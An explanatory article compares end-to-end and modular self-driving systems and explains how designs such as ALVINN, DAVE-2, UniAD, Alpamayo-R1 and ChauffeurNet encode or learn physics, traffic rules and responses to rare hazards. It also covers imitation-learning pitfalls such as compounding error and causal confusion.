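# End-to-end driving models: what they know of physics, traffic law and ethics, and how they handle rare situations

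## What an end-to-end driving model is, and what built-in knowledge would mean

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network, or a chain of them, that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or into steering and pedal commands. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines such systems as "fully differentiable programs", so training can trace an error in the final path back through every stage and adjust all the stages together. The idea dates from 1988, when a small network called ALVINN produced steering commands from camera and laser range finder data. Most developers have since built self-driving cars as modular systems instead, with separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, joined by interfaces that people defined.

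The two designs store their knowledge of the road in different places. An engineer can open a file in a modular system and find the rule about solid lines, but an end-to-end model often has no such file. One scene can be used to compare them. A car is driving on a road with one lane in each direction and a solid line down the middle, and a mattress is lying in the car's lane.

### The mattress in a modular system

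*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual sequence of stages in automated driving. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) collect data, and a localisation stage matches the data to a detailed map to locate the car. Perception finds objects, classifies them and estimates their position and speed. Prediction forecasts how they will move over the next several seconds, planning generates a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

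Perception has to assign the mattress a label from a list that people chose in advance. ROS's *ObjectClassification*, a message format for the Robot Operating System (a common software framework for robots), has twelve labels. They include unknown, car, truck, pedestrian, animal and "hazard", with one label for things a car can safely drive over, such as a leaf, and one for things it can drive under. There is no label for a mattress, so it will probably come out as "unknown" or "hazard", with a probability attached. The part that recognises objects is often a trained network, so even here nobody wrote down what a mattress looks like, but people did write the labels and what the car does about each one.

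The public documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, shows what such instructions look like. The module described in *Avoidance module for static objects* plans paths around stopped objects, including unknown ones by default. Each class of object has its own clearances. For a car, the module tries to leave an extra 0.3 metres and never goes below a hard minimum of 0.2 metres, or 0.7 if the car is parked and a door might open. For an unknown object, the hard minimum is minus 0.2 metres. Taken at face value, that lets the path cut 20 centimetres into the padded outline the software draws around the mattress. Perhaps the developers did not want the car to stop for every stray detection. Anybody can read the number, object to it and change it.

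If there is no room to pass, a different Autoware module, the obstacle-stop module, has to stop the car. It checks the object's type and its sideways distance from the planned path, places a stopping point a set margin short of the object, and calculates the deceleration needed to stop there. If that deceleration exceeds a set limit, the module cancels the planned stop, because its developers do not assume sudden emergency braking. This choice is debatable, and critics can challenge it because the developers wrote it down.

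The physics is there too. Autoware's *obstacle cruise planner*, which keeps the car a safe distance from moving vehicles, contains this equation:

d = v·t + ½·a·t² + v²/(2a) − v₀²/(2a₀)

Here d is the safe distance, v the car's speed, a its acceleration or deceleration, and t the delay before it brakes; v₀ and a₀ are the speed and deceleration of the vehicle ahead. For a stationary object, the last term is zero. As an illustration, with a delay of one second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 72 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). At half that speed it is 24.5 metres, about a third as much. The program gets this relation right at any speed, including speeds nobody tested, because a programmer wrote the square of the speed into it.

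The solid line is an entry in the map. Autoware uses Lanelet2, a software library for road maps. *Tagging Linestrings*, a page in Lanelet2's documentation, has a table in which a solid line means no lane change and a dashed line means that one is possible. Mapmakers can override these defaults with a tag. Autoware's guide for mapmakers, *Lane*, instructs them to tag a white solid line between lanes in Japan as permitting a lane change and a yellow one as forbidding it. The guide cites Article 26-2 of Japan's Road Traffic Act and refers mapmakers to local law for other countries.

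To swerve round a mattress, which is not quite a lane change, Autoware relies on whether the two lanes share a boundary in the map and on a setting called use_lane_type. By default, this setting allows the car into the oncoming lane. The campus example in Autoware's *planning tuning* changes that one value so that the car keeps to lanes going its own way. An engineer can check in the code whether the solid-line tag also restricts the swerve.

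Even with these rules, a modular car may handle a mattress in the road badly. Autoware's developers say that their rules cannot ensure that the car avoids a collision in complex cases. The module that applies them cannot steer the car around a vehicle that has broken down in the middle of the lane. If an oncoming vehicle appears after the car has begun to swerve, the module neither cancels the swerve nor inserts a stop, so another module or a human operator would have to step in.

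The interfaces lose information as well. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that object detection typically outputs only a box and a class label and drops the rest of the scene. The planner then receives a box marked "unknown", so it can't use the fact that the object is soft or that the van ahead has two more mattresses on its roof.

### The same mattress in an end-to-end model

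The camera image enters a neural network as a large grid of numbers. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds the results, and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats this in each layer, and may have millions or billions of weights in total. The last layer outputs a path, for example a list of points the car should reach over the next few seconds.

The network's weights start out random, so the path it outputs is random too. During training, a program feeds the network a recorded situation and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of recordings.

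In imitation learning, the desired output is whatever the recorded driver did. Chen and colleagues give the quantity that the simplest version, behaviour cloning, tries to make as small as possible:

E₍s,a₎ ℓ(π_θ(s), a)

In this expression, s is the situation, a is the driver's action, π_θ is the network with weights θ, and ℓ measures how far the network's action is from the driver's. E is the average over all the recordings.

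The expression has no term for obstacles, braking distance or solid lines, but any of the three can still affect what the network does. If the recorded drivers braked for things in the road, weights that produce braking give a smaller loss, and training will tend to find them. If those drivers braked earlier when they were going faster, the path may come to depend on speed roughly as in the equation above, at least over the range of speeds in the recordings. Drivers mostly stay behind solid lines but sometimes cross them to get past something. The network can learn to do the same, including in situations where the drivers should not have crossed.

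To give an unknown object more room, an engineer has to change the recordings or the loss, or add something outside the network, because they cannot find the counterpart of the minus 0.2 metres in the network and edit it.

The model's behaviour then depends on the recordings. The range of situations in them, and how often each occurs, make up the training distribution. Most of it is routine driving, and Chen and colleagues give the example of following a lane for many frames. They point out that safety-critical situations are rare, very different from one another and hard to stage in the real world. Examples include a mattress in the lane, a ladder, a loose horse and a traffic light on the back of a lorry. Each is rare, but together these situations, which engineers call the long tail, account for a real share of the danger. The network described here has no built-in "unknown" label for them,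 and it produces a path for any image, however strange.

### How much structure an end-to-end model can keep

That description fits the simplest kind of end-to-end model. Critics often call all end-to-end models black boxes, meaning that an observer can see the inputs and outputs but cannot trace the decision through readable steps. Chen and colleagues reject this as a definition, writing that the approach "does not necessarily indicate one black box". Several of the strongest systems in their survey kept separate modules for separate tasks and trained them all together.

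*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "end-to-end" "overloaded". In its narrowest sense, the term means a network that goes straight from camera to controls. Many current systems also build a view of the scene from above, a list of tracked objects or a grid of occupied space. The paper still counts these systems as end-to-end because their developers train or couple those parts to serve the final driving plan.

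An end-to-end model may therefore draw a box around the mattress while planning a path. The box shows that the network can extract the mattress's position from the image, but not that the path depends on the box. According to Chen and colleagues, most designs of this sort use such outputs as extra training tasks, with no explicit effect on the final driving decision.

Other designs add written rules back in. Some generate many candidate paths and score them with a formula that includes traffic rules and comfort limits, and others run a safety check on the path that the network outputs. Designs with and without such rules are both called "end-to-end", so finding out what people wrote into a particular car requires looking at its design.

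### Explicit knowledge, implicit knowledge and three separate claims

The braking equation is explicit knowledge because people wrote it into the system and can read, check and change it before the car moves. If a network brakes earlier at higher speed because its training recordings showed drivers doing so, it has implicit knowledge, a regularity it acts on that exists only in its weights. Engineers have to run experiments on the network to find such knowledge, and a result at 50 km/h on a dry road may not hold at 90 km/h in the rain.

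Explicit knowledge can fail in its own way. If perception labels the mattress as safe to drive over, the car never applies the braking rule, even though the rule is correct and still in the program.

The main argument for end-to-end learning is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe engineers spending years adding special cases for rare events that human drivers handle intuitively. They argue that a network trained on enough driving can respond sensibly to events that nobody programmed it to handle.

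The main worry is that the network has few recordings of rare events to learn from. A learned system also lacks the precise mathematical guarantees that rule-based methods can offer, so a developer may not find out what the network failed to learn until the car encounters a situation that requires it.

When people object that an end-to-end car has no built-in knowledge of physics, law or ethics, they may be making any of three claims:

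- Nobody wrote the knowledge into the model.
- The model did not learn the knowledge from its training.
- The car fails in rare situations because the knowledge is missing.

The claim that nobody wrote this knowledge into the model is the easiest to check, since it only takes a look at the design and the training objective. It is true of a plain behaviour-cloning network but partly false of a system that scores its paths against traffic rules. Even where it is true, the model may have learned the knowledge in training, just as most human drivers slow down for a mattress in the road without having been taught a braking equation.

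Tests of what a model has learned can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, a program scores the model's planned path against a recorded drive, and nothing the model does changes what happens next. If the recorded driver went around a mattress in the road and the model plans to stop behind it, the model gets a poor score for what may be the better decision. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection using a merging lane, where moving over now and moving over later can both be right. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in simulation or on a road, and its actions affect what happens next, so if it brakes late, it may hit the mattress. Chen and colleagues recommend realistic closed-loop testing wherever it is available, but caution that simulator results may not carry over to the road.

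The claim that missing knowledge caused a failure is the hardest to establish, because a crash has many possible causes. If a car hits a mattress, its camera may have been dirty, its network may have detected the mattress but planned badly, or its plan may have been sound but its brakes poor. An investigator has to rule out these other causes before attributing the crash to missing knowledge.

It also matters who is responsible for the driving. Under driver assistance, including the advanced "supervised" systems that Nebot and Berrio Perez discuss, the car may do all the steering and braking, but a human watches the road, remains responsible and must be ready to take over instantly. In driverless operation, which the industry calls Level 4 when it is limited to defined areas and conditions, no human in the car has that job. A gap in the model's knowledge that a supervising driver can correct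 by taking the wheel can therefore cause a collision in a driverless car, and only the collision is likely to appear in crash statistics.

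## Designing the network: inputs, outputs and intermediate tasks

Engineers who design an end-to-end model choose what information the network receives, how it arranges that information internally and what form its output takes, rather than writing rules for specific hazards such as a mattress in the road. With each choice, they either build in some knowledge of geometry, motion or traffic law or leave the network to learn it in training.

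### Inputs

A network cannot learn to respond to information that is missing from its inputs. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a network that the chipmaker NVIDIA built to steer a car using one forward-facing camera. DAVE-2 processed one image at a time, and a still image does not show the car's speed, so the network had no measurement from which to learn that a faster car needs more room. Later designs often add several past frames and a record of the car's own motion.

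Lidar directly measures the distance to an obstacle, such as a mattress. A network with only cameras has to learn in training to estimate that distance from images. Adding lidar or radar gives the network a physical measurement, but no rule about what to do with it.

A detailed map can encode traffic law, as Autoware's map does with solid lines. Without such a map, a network has to detect the lines in the camera image and learn what they mean from the driving recordings.

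The camera image also doesn't show which way the car should go at a junction. Pomerleau reported in *ALVINN* that his 1988 network could produce two very different directions at a fork, so the steering often swung between them. *Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) describes two remedies that Codevilla and colleagues proposed for networks like DAVE-2. In one, a navigation command switches between three small networks, each specialised in one action at an intersection. In the other, the command is just an extra input. The command carries no legal information in either design, so the network still has to recognise a no-left-turn sign in the image.

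Route information can matter a good deal. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA tested a driving model open-loop with and without the route, measuring the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the model's six predicted paths. Over about six seconds, that distance fell from 0.955 metres without the route to 0.794 metres with it. Some apparent planning errors in such a test may therefore arise only because the model did not know where the driver was going.

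### Internal form

ALVINN connected every input to every unit in its middle layer, so its design did not encode which pixels were next to each other. Pomerleau suggested local connections as a later improvement, to build the two-dimensional structure of images into the network. DAVE-2 does this with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and apply the same weights everywhere, so a pattern learned in one corner can also be detected in another.

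In a camera image, a metre of road close to the car takes up far more pixels than a metre further away. Many newer networks therefore rearrange the image features into a bird's-eye grid, a view from above in which a metre takes up the same space everywhere. Engineers typically supply the position and angle of each camera for this step, which builds the geometry of the cameras into the network.

The network can also store the scene as object queries. A query is a list of numbers that the network updates until it describes one thing in the scene, such as a van. This design assumes that traffic consists of separate things that persist from one frame to the next. A query can hold more than a labelled box, so it could in principle record that the van has two more mattresses on its roof.

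None of these forms includes traffic law. For example, a grid can record where a solid line is without recording any restriction on crossing it.

### Output

DAVE-2 outputs a single number for steering, which causes trouble when there are two good ways to steer. Training reduces the squared difference between this number and the driver's. If half the recorded drivers passed a mattress on the left and half on the right, the best output by this measure is the average, which steers straight at the mattress. ALVINN had 45 output units, one per curvature, so left and right could both score highly. It then chose the curvature with the highest score, which is why it could swing back and forth at a fork.

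*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, sorts the outputs of recent models into four types. Some models write their action as text or coded tokens, and some calculate its numerical values directly. Others select a path from a set of candidates, and the rest start from random noise and refine it into a path. Models that select or refine can keep a left-hand path and a right-hand path as separate options. If engineers write the list of candidates themselves, they can also restrict it to paths that a car can physically drive.

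A car cannot execute a path directly, so a conventional controller usually converts it into steering, throttle and braking, using equations of vehicle motion that people wrote. In NVIDIA's simulated tests of Alpamayo-R1, a model predictive controller repeatedly calculated the commands that would keep the car closest to the planned path. Even DAVE-2's steering output needed translating when NVIDIA put such a network on the Husky, a robot that turns by driving its wheels at different speeds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports that the team found by trial which wheel speeds matched each steering command. So an end-to-end car normally contains some hand-written physics, but a good controller will accurately follow even a bad path.

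### ALVINN and DAVE-2: from image to steering

ALVINN received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one number that recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 steering units and one unit for the brightness of the road. The network had roughly 37,000 weights.

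Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 artificial road scenes, drawn by a program he wrote, rather than on human driving. For each scene, the correct answer was the curvature that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, so people had written the goal of road-following into the training examples. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human driver in under five minutes.

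The trained network drove a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau then examined its weights. When all the training roads had the same width, the middle units typically responded to whole roads in particular positions. When the widths varied, a typical unit responded to a single road edge. He concluded that "the data, not the programmer" determined which features of the image mattered.

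Inspecting a network's weights can give a misleading picture of which inputs it relies on. When Pomerleau replaced ALVINN's laser range finder input with a constant, obstacle-free image, its driving did not get noticeably worse. Yet the weights on that input showed a sensible pattern, in which obstacles beside the expected road raised a unit's activity and obstacles on the road lowered it. Someone who looked only at those weights might have concluded that ALVINN relied on the laser to stay on the road.

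DAVE-2 was larger, with nine layers and about 250,000 weights, and it learned from human steering. By March 2016 Bojarski and colleagues had collected about 72 hours of driving. To train lane-following, they kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane. The network's output was 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite but 1/r is zero, and 1/r passes smoothly from negative values for left turns to positive values for right turns. It also describes a turn independently of the car, since the steering-wheel angle needed for the same turn varies between cars.

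On a typical drive in New Jersey, DAVE-2 steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. The network had no output for speed, so it could not have stopped for a mattress on the road even if it had detected one.

Bojarski and colleagues also examined the output of their network's first two layers. For an image of an unpaved road, these layers produced clear outlines of the road's edges, although nobody had labelled road edges in the training data. For an image of a forest with no road, they produced mostly noise. This is good evidence that training on steering alone can teach a network to detect roads. It does not show how later layers use the outlines, and Bojarski and colleagues admit that they cannot separate the part of the network that finds features from the part that steers.

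### UniAD: a chain of tasks trained for the plan

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, put much more structure into UniAD. Guan and colleagues call it a conceptual turning point because it treats perception and prediction as work done for the sake of the plan. UniAD takes images from several cameras and a command to turn left, turn right or keep forward. It converts the images into a bird's-eye grid of features, which then pass through a chain of modules:

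- TrackFormer detects other road users and follows them from frame to frame, using one query for each. It also keeps a query for the car itself.
- MapFormer finds lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area.
- MotionFormer forecasts several possible paths for every road user.
- OccFormer predicts which cells of the grid road users will occupy at each future step.
- The planner combines the car's own query with the turn command, draws on the bird's-eye features and outputs waypoints.

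Because the modules pass queries to each other instead of finished boxes, training can adjust the earlier modules to improve the plan. Engineers can still read out the boxes, lane lines and forecasts, which helps them diagnose failures. If a car drives toward a mattress that is missing from every output, they should check perception first. If the mattress appears in the outputs but the planned path still goes through it, the planner is more likely at fault.

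UniAD does contain one written link between what it detects and what it does. After the planner outputs a path τ̂, a separate calculation looks for a corrected path τ that makes this cost as small as possible:

f(τ) = λ₁‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂ Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ)

The first term keeps the new path close to the original one. In the second, Ôₜ is the set of occupied cells at time t, and D grows as the path comes near them. People chose the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which set the relative importance of the two terms. Because the formula balances these terms, it favors paths away from obstacles but does not rule out a collision.

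The formula may not include the mattress. OccFormer builds its occupied cells from the road users that TrackFormer tracks, so an object that TrackFormer doesn't track adds nothing to the second term. The planner also uses the bird's-eye features directly, so it could still avoid the mattress, but only through learned behavior. The formula also has no term for lane dividers or red lights, so UniAD can mark a divider perfectly and still plan a path across it.

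Hu and colleagues also built in some physics through penalties on jerk, curvature, the rate at which curvature changes, acceleration and sideways acceleration. They use these penalties only during training, to smooth the example paths that the motion forecaster learns from, and not to check what the network later outputs.

*PPAD* (2023), which proposes a rival design, criticises UniAD for not interacting explicitly with its own occupancy grid. UniAD's correction formula does use the grid, but only after the planner has produced its path. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) adds that UniAD was validated only in open loop.

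### Alpamayo-R1: a vision-language-action model

A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text together. A vision-language-action model also outputs physical actions, such as driving. Alpamayo-R1 combines a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason with a second network, the action expert, that produces the path.

The model's default image encoder cuts each picture into patches and turns them into tokens, the units that language models process. A 448-by-280-pixel picture becomes 160 tokens. Other tokens represent the car's past motion and, optionally, instructions in words. The model then writes a short explanation of what it will do and why, such as slowing for a stop sign.

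The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in steps. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action expert uses the stored internal values of the matching layer in the language model. Those values cover both the images and the written explanation, so the explanation is only one influence on the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a case from a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, in which an altered image changed the explanation from moving right to moving left while the path stayed about the same.

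The action expert does not output positions. NVIDIA found that training on raw positions was sensitive to sensor noise, so the model outputs an acceleration a and a curvature κ for each of 64 steps of a tenth of a second. Written equations turn these into a path:

v′ = v + a·Δt

θ′ = θ + κ·v·Δt + ½·κ·a·Δt²

Here v is the speed, θ the direction in which the car points, and Δt the length of a step. v′ and θ′ are the values one step later. Two more equations move the car forward in the direction it points. Whatever the network outputs, the path cannot jump sideways or turn the car on the spot. The designers built this physical constraint into the model, so it holds even in situations that were absent from the training data.

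The equations don't account for tyre grip. At 20 metres per second on a curve with a radius of 10 metres, the sideways acceleration is v²κ, or 40 metres per second squared. That is about four times gravity and far more than ordinary tyres can provide, but the equations will still produce waypoints for the path. Only the training, any limits on the output values or the downstream controller can rule out such a path.

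Traffic law enters the design through the labels on the training examples. Annotators choose from a fixed list of driving decisions, one of which is to cross a lane line briefly and deliberately to get around a blockage, as the mattress requires. They can also record whether the line was solid or dashed if this affected the decision. The model may learn from these labels that solid lines matter, but the design has no rule that forces it to obey them.

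### What the companies disclose

Tesla describes the most direct route from sensors to controls. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, said in a talk transcribed as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that the system no longer does "explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries. He said the network can output these, which can help in training, but only the control actions matter in the car and "everything else is auxiliary". According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he also wrote that training adjusts the whole network, from the controls back to the sensor inputs.

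Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, listed the inputs as camera video, maps and navigation, the car's motion, and audio. The network outputs the next steering and acceleration, so it seems to do the job that other designs leave to a path-following controller. Something still has to turn the requested acceleration into motor power or brake pressure. In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy did not give the network's size or layout, or mention whether any hand-written limit can overrule it.

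Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, gives a commercial reason for using one network. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues that building a separate network for each application would overload the company. This explains why Wayve wants a model that generalises across cars, but not what the network outputs or what checks surround it.

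Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, distinguishes its design from both "pure end-to-end" and modular systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two networks that feed a third. A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects as well as learned features. A slower vision-language model handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The third network predicts what other road users will do, draws a map and generates paths for the car. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, justifies the fast network with the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter".

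The Waymo model is end-to-end in the sense that training signals run through all of it. The car as a whole is only partly end-to-end, because a separate onboard layer verifies each path the model generates. This layer may use the model's readable outputs, since Waymo says that its lists of objects and road features support safety validation while the car is driving. The company does not disclose which checks the layer runs or what the car does when a path fails them. EMMA, a published Waymo research model, should not be mistaken for the system in the taxis. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* shows that EMMA takes camera images, a route command and the car's past motion as text, but no lidar or radar, and returns waypoints.

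NVIDIA discloses the most, because it publishes the weights and code of its Alpamayo models. *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) lists a language model with 32 billion weights and an action expert with 2.3 billion. In the published examples, the model takes four frames from each of six cameras and outputs 64 waypoints over 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA measured its memory use at about 70 gigabytes on a data-centre chip. NVIDIA intends carmakers to use it as a teacher to train smaller models that fit on a car's computer and form part of their own driving software. Outsiders can examine the teacher in detail, but they would have to test each carmaker's smaller model separately to find out what it retained from the teacher.

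## Training the model by copying drivers and by simulated practice

Training sets a network's weights. Developers use imitation learning, in which the network learns to copy recorded drivers, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises in a simulator while a program scores the results. The choice affects what the network can learn about a hazard such as a mattress in the road, because recordings only show what drivers did, whereas the scoring program can also penalise crashes that no recorded driver had.

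### What the imitation loss rewards

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, used the behaviour-cloning loss to train a network to drive in the CARLA simulator. The network received the camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and the loss compared its output with the driver's use of the controls.

This loss does not depend on why the driver acted. A driver who slows down beside a row of parked cars may have seen a child between two of them, or she may be looking for a house number. In both cases, a network that brakes when she did gets a low loss, whatever part of the image it used. If she rolls through a stop sign, the network gets a smaller loss for rolling through it too. The simplest losses also count errors by size alone, so a path 30 centimetres too far left adds the same loss beside a cyclist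 as on an empty road.

The averaging problem in DAVE-2's steering comes from the same arithmetic. Suppose half the drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of the mattress's centre and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. A network that always goes left has no error half the time and is 3 metres off the other half, so its average squared error is 4.5. A network that drives straight at the mattress is always 1.5 metres off, so its average squared error is only 2.25, and training will favour it. Codevilla and colleagues used the absolute difference instead of the square. In this example, that gives both networks an average error of 1.5, so the loss favours neither avoiding the mattress nor hitting it.

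A network can avoid this by predicting several possibilities with a probability for each. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a Waymo model that lays a grid over a top-down view of the scene and gives each cell a probability of being the car's next position. With the drivers split evenly, the loss is lowest when the left-hand and right-hand cells get one half each and the mattress gets almost nothing. The program then picks the most likely cell and stores it in a memory that feeds into the next prediction, so a path that starts on the left can continue on the left. Other models output several complete paths. In both designs, the probabilities reflect how often drivers chose each side, which may not match how safe each side was.

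### How small errors compound

A network trained to copy good drivers learns from the situations those drivers got into, but when it drives, its own actions determine what it sees next. If it drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, it is in a position the recorded drivers were rarely in. Its next output is then likely to be worse, and the drift may grow.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a limit on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

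J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the network's total cost over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π*) is the expert's total cost. The error rate ε is the chance, at each step, that the network chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert encounters. With an error rate of 0.001, the added cost can reach 10 out of a possible 100 over 100 steps, and 40 over 200 steps. T is squared because the first mistake can happen at any step and, in the worst case, every later step also goes wrong.

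Ross and colleagues prove a different bound for a network with a low error rate in the situations that it gets into itself:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the same error rate over the same 100 steps adds at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

That comparison somewhat favours the second network, because an error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach in situations full of the network's own mistakes than in an expert's driving. Also, u is small only where an expert could recover. A driver can easily correct a slight drift on an empty road, but cannot undo pulling out in front of a lorry. For mistakes of that kind, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is then no better than the first. Both formulas give only upper bounds. Some problems reach the quadratic bound, but a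 particular driving network may do far better.

### Teaching the network to recover

The usual remedy is to show the network situations that good drivers avoid and how to recover from them. A careful human driver rarely demonstrates how to get back from the edge of the road, so for the later version of ALVINN, Pomerleau shifted the camera images sideways in software, as if the vehicle were off-centre, and paired each one with steering that would bring it back. Bojarski and colleagues used extra cameras on the car to get off-centre views for DAVE-2.

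Their simulated tests also show how a score can hide compounding error. Whenever the car drifted more than a metre from the centre line, the simulator counted a six-second human intervention and restarted the car from the centre. Ten interventions in ten minutes would therefore give 90% autonomy. The score measures how often the car drifted that far, but not where it would have ended up without help.

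Ross and colleagues proposed a more general method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. An expert drives, and a network trains on the recordings.
2. The network drives, and a program records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert states the right action for each of those situations.
4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new network on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

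With enough rounds, the new examples cover the mistakes the network makes. Ross and colleagues prove that one of the networks will then meet the uTε bound, plus a constant. They tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and on playing Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods.

On a real road, step 2 lets a half-trained network make mistakes near other people. DAgger lets the expert drive part of the time while the network collects examples, which helps in the early rounds. Step 3 is also awkward because a person has to say how they would have steered while the network was steering. Both steps are much easier in a simulator, where the expert can be a program.

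ChauffeurNet's developers created artificial mistakes instead. Their network only plans the car's path. A separate perception system draws the scene from above, and a conventional controller follows the planned path. The developers started with about 60 days of continuous expert driving. In some examples, they moved the middle of the recorded path by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees at that point, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original route. They deliberately kept the altered paths that ran off the road or into other vehicles.

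They also added penalties to the imitation loss. The one for collisions is:

L = (1/WH) Σₓ Σᵧ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

W and H are the width and height of the picture in pixels. B is the network's estimate of the probability that the car covers a pixel, and Obj is 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere. The penalty grows as the car's planned position overlaps more with another road user. A similar formula penalises leaving the road. Nobody crashed in the original recordings, so a network that copied them well would have learned almost nothing from the collision penalty without the altered paths, which include collisions.

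Altered paths also create a new problem, because a network that copied one into a parked car would learn to crash. In their final version, Bansal and colleagues randomly switched off the imitation loss for each example with a 50% chance, leaving only penalties, such as those for collisions and leaving the road, and some side tasks.

Five versions of the model were tested in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each scene. With a car parked at the side of the road, the final version hit it in 10% of the variations, and some of those collisions happened at speeds that may have left no time to swerve. The other four versions hit it about half the time. When the model's car started off-centre on a bend, the version trained only by copying never recovered, and the final version always did. But behind a slow car, the final version twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge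 of the road. A version that merely gave imitation less weight did better there.

Open-loop scores ranked these models in the wrong order. On 10,000 recorded examples, the model trained only to copy drivers stayed closer to the human path than the final version, although it drove far worse. Bansal and colleagues later tested the final version in a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns, but they did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planners.

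The collision penalty would probably not have helped with the mattress. Obj marks only moving road users, such as vehicles and pedestrians, so an object lying in the lane adds nothing to the penalty unless the perception system misclassifies it as one.

### Causal confusion

A network can also learn the right action from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. One network is given images of the road and the dashboard, and another is given images of only the road. Both reach a low training loss, but the first may have learned to brake whenever the light is on. If it has, it never starts braking when it drives by itself, because the light comes on only after the brake is pressed. The light is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the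 training data but is not the reason for it.

The dashboard is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, except that some were also given the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the picture. These networks either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the others but scored worse when they played.

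De Haan and colleagues cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past path predicted recorded driving better than an otherwise identical network without it. When the two networks drove, the one with the past path needed 2.94 interventions on average, compared with 1.30 for the other, and had 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. The collision counts varied so much that their ranges overlap, but the network with the past path did worse on every driving measure.

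The likely reason is that a car's recent motion reveals what the driver was already doing. Bansal and colleagues describe a network that stops at a stop sign only if the car has already begun to slow down. This works on recordings, where the human driver has always begun to slow down, but when the network drives on its own, it never starts slowing and drives past the sign. To prevent this, they hid the past path in half of the training examples. They then tested the final version on 20 simulated scenes, with and without the stop sign, and it responded correctly each time. This is better evidence than a low loss because they changed only the supposed cause.

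Codevilla and colleagues found a related failure, which they call the inertia problem, in their simulated car. In the recordings, a car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped a moment later. A network that receives the car's speed can therefore get a low loss by predicting that a stopped car will stay stopped. When that network drives, it may stop at a light and never start moving again.

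To measure this, they trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in one simulated town by a program with perfect information about the scene. They counted a trip as an inertia failure if it timed out after the car had stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds. The share of trips that failed this way rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions the networks trained on only 10 hours had the best overall results. More hours in one town mostly added similar ordinary driving, so this result is weak evidence about larger and more varied collections.

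The researchers then also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely less on the speed reading and more on visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road or a green light. Some cars still got stuck, but in a new town with new weather, the share of successful trips rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

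Chance also had a large effect on how the networks drove. Two networks differed only in the random numbers used in training, but in dense traffic one hit other vehicles more often and the other kept stopping for no reason. A developer who trains only one network therefore can't tell how much of its behaviour comes from the data.

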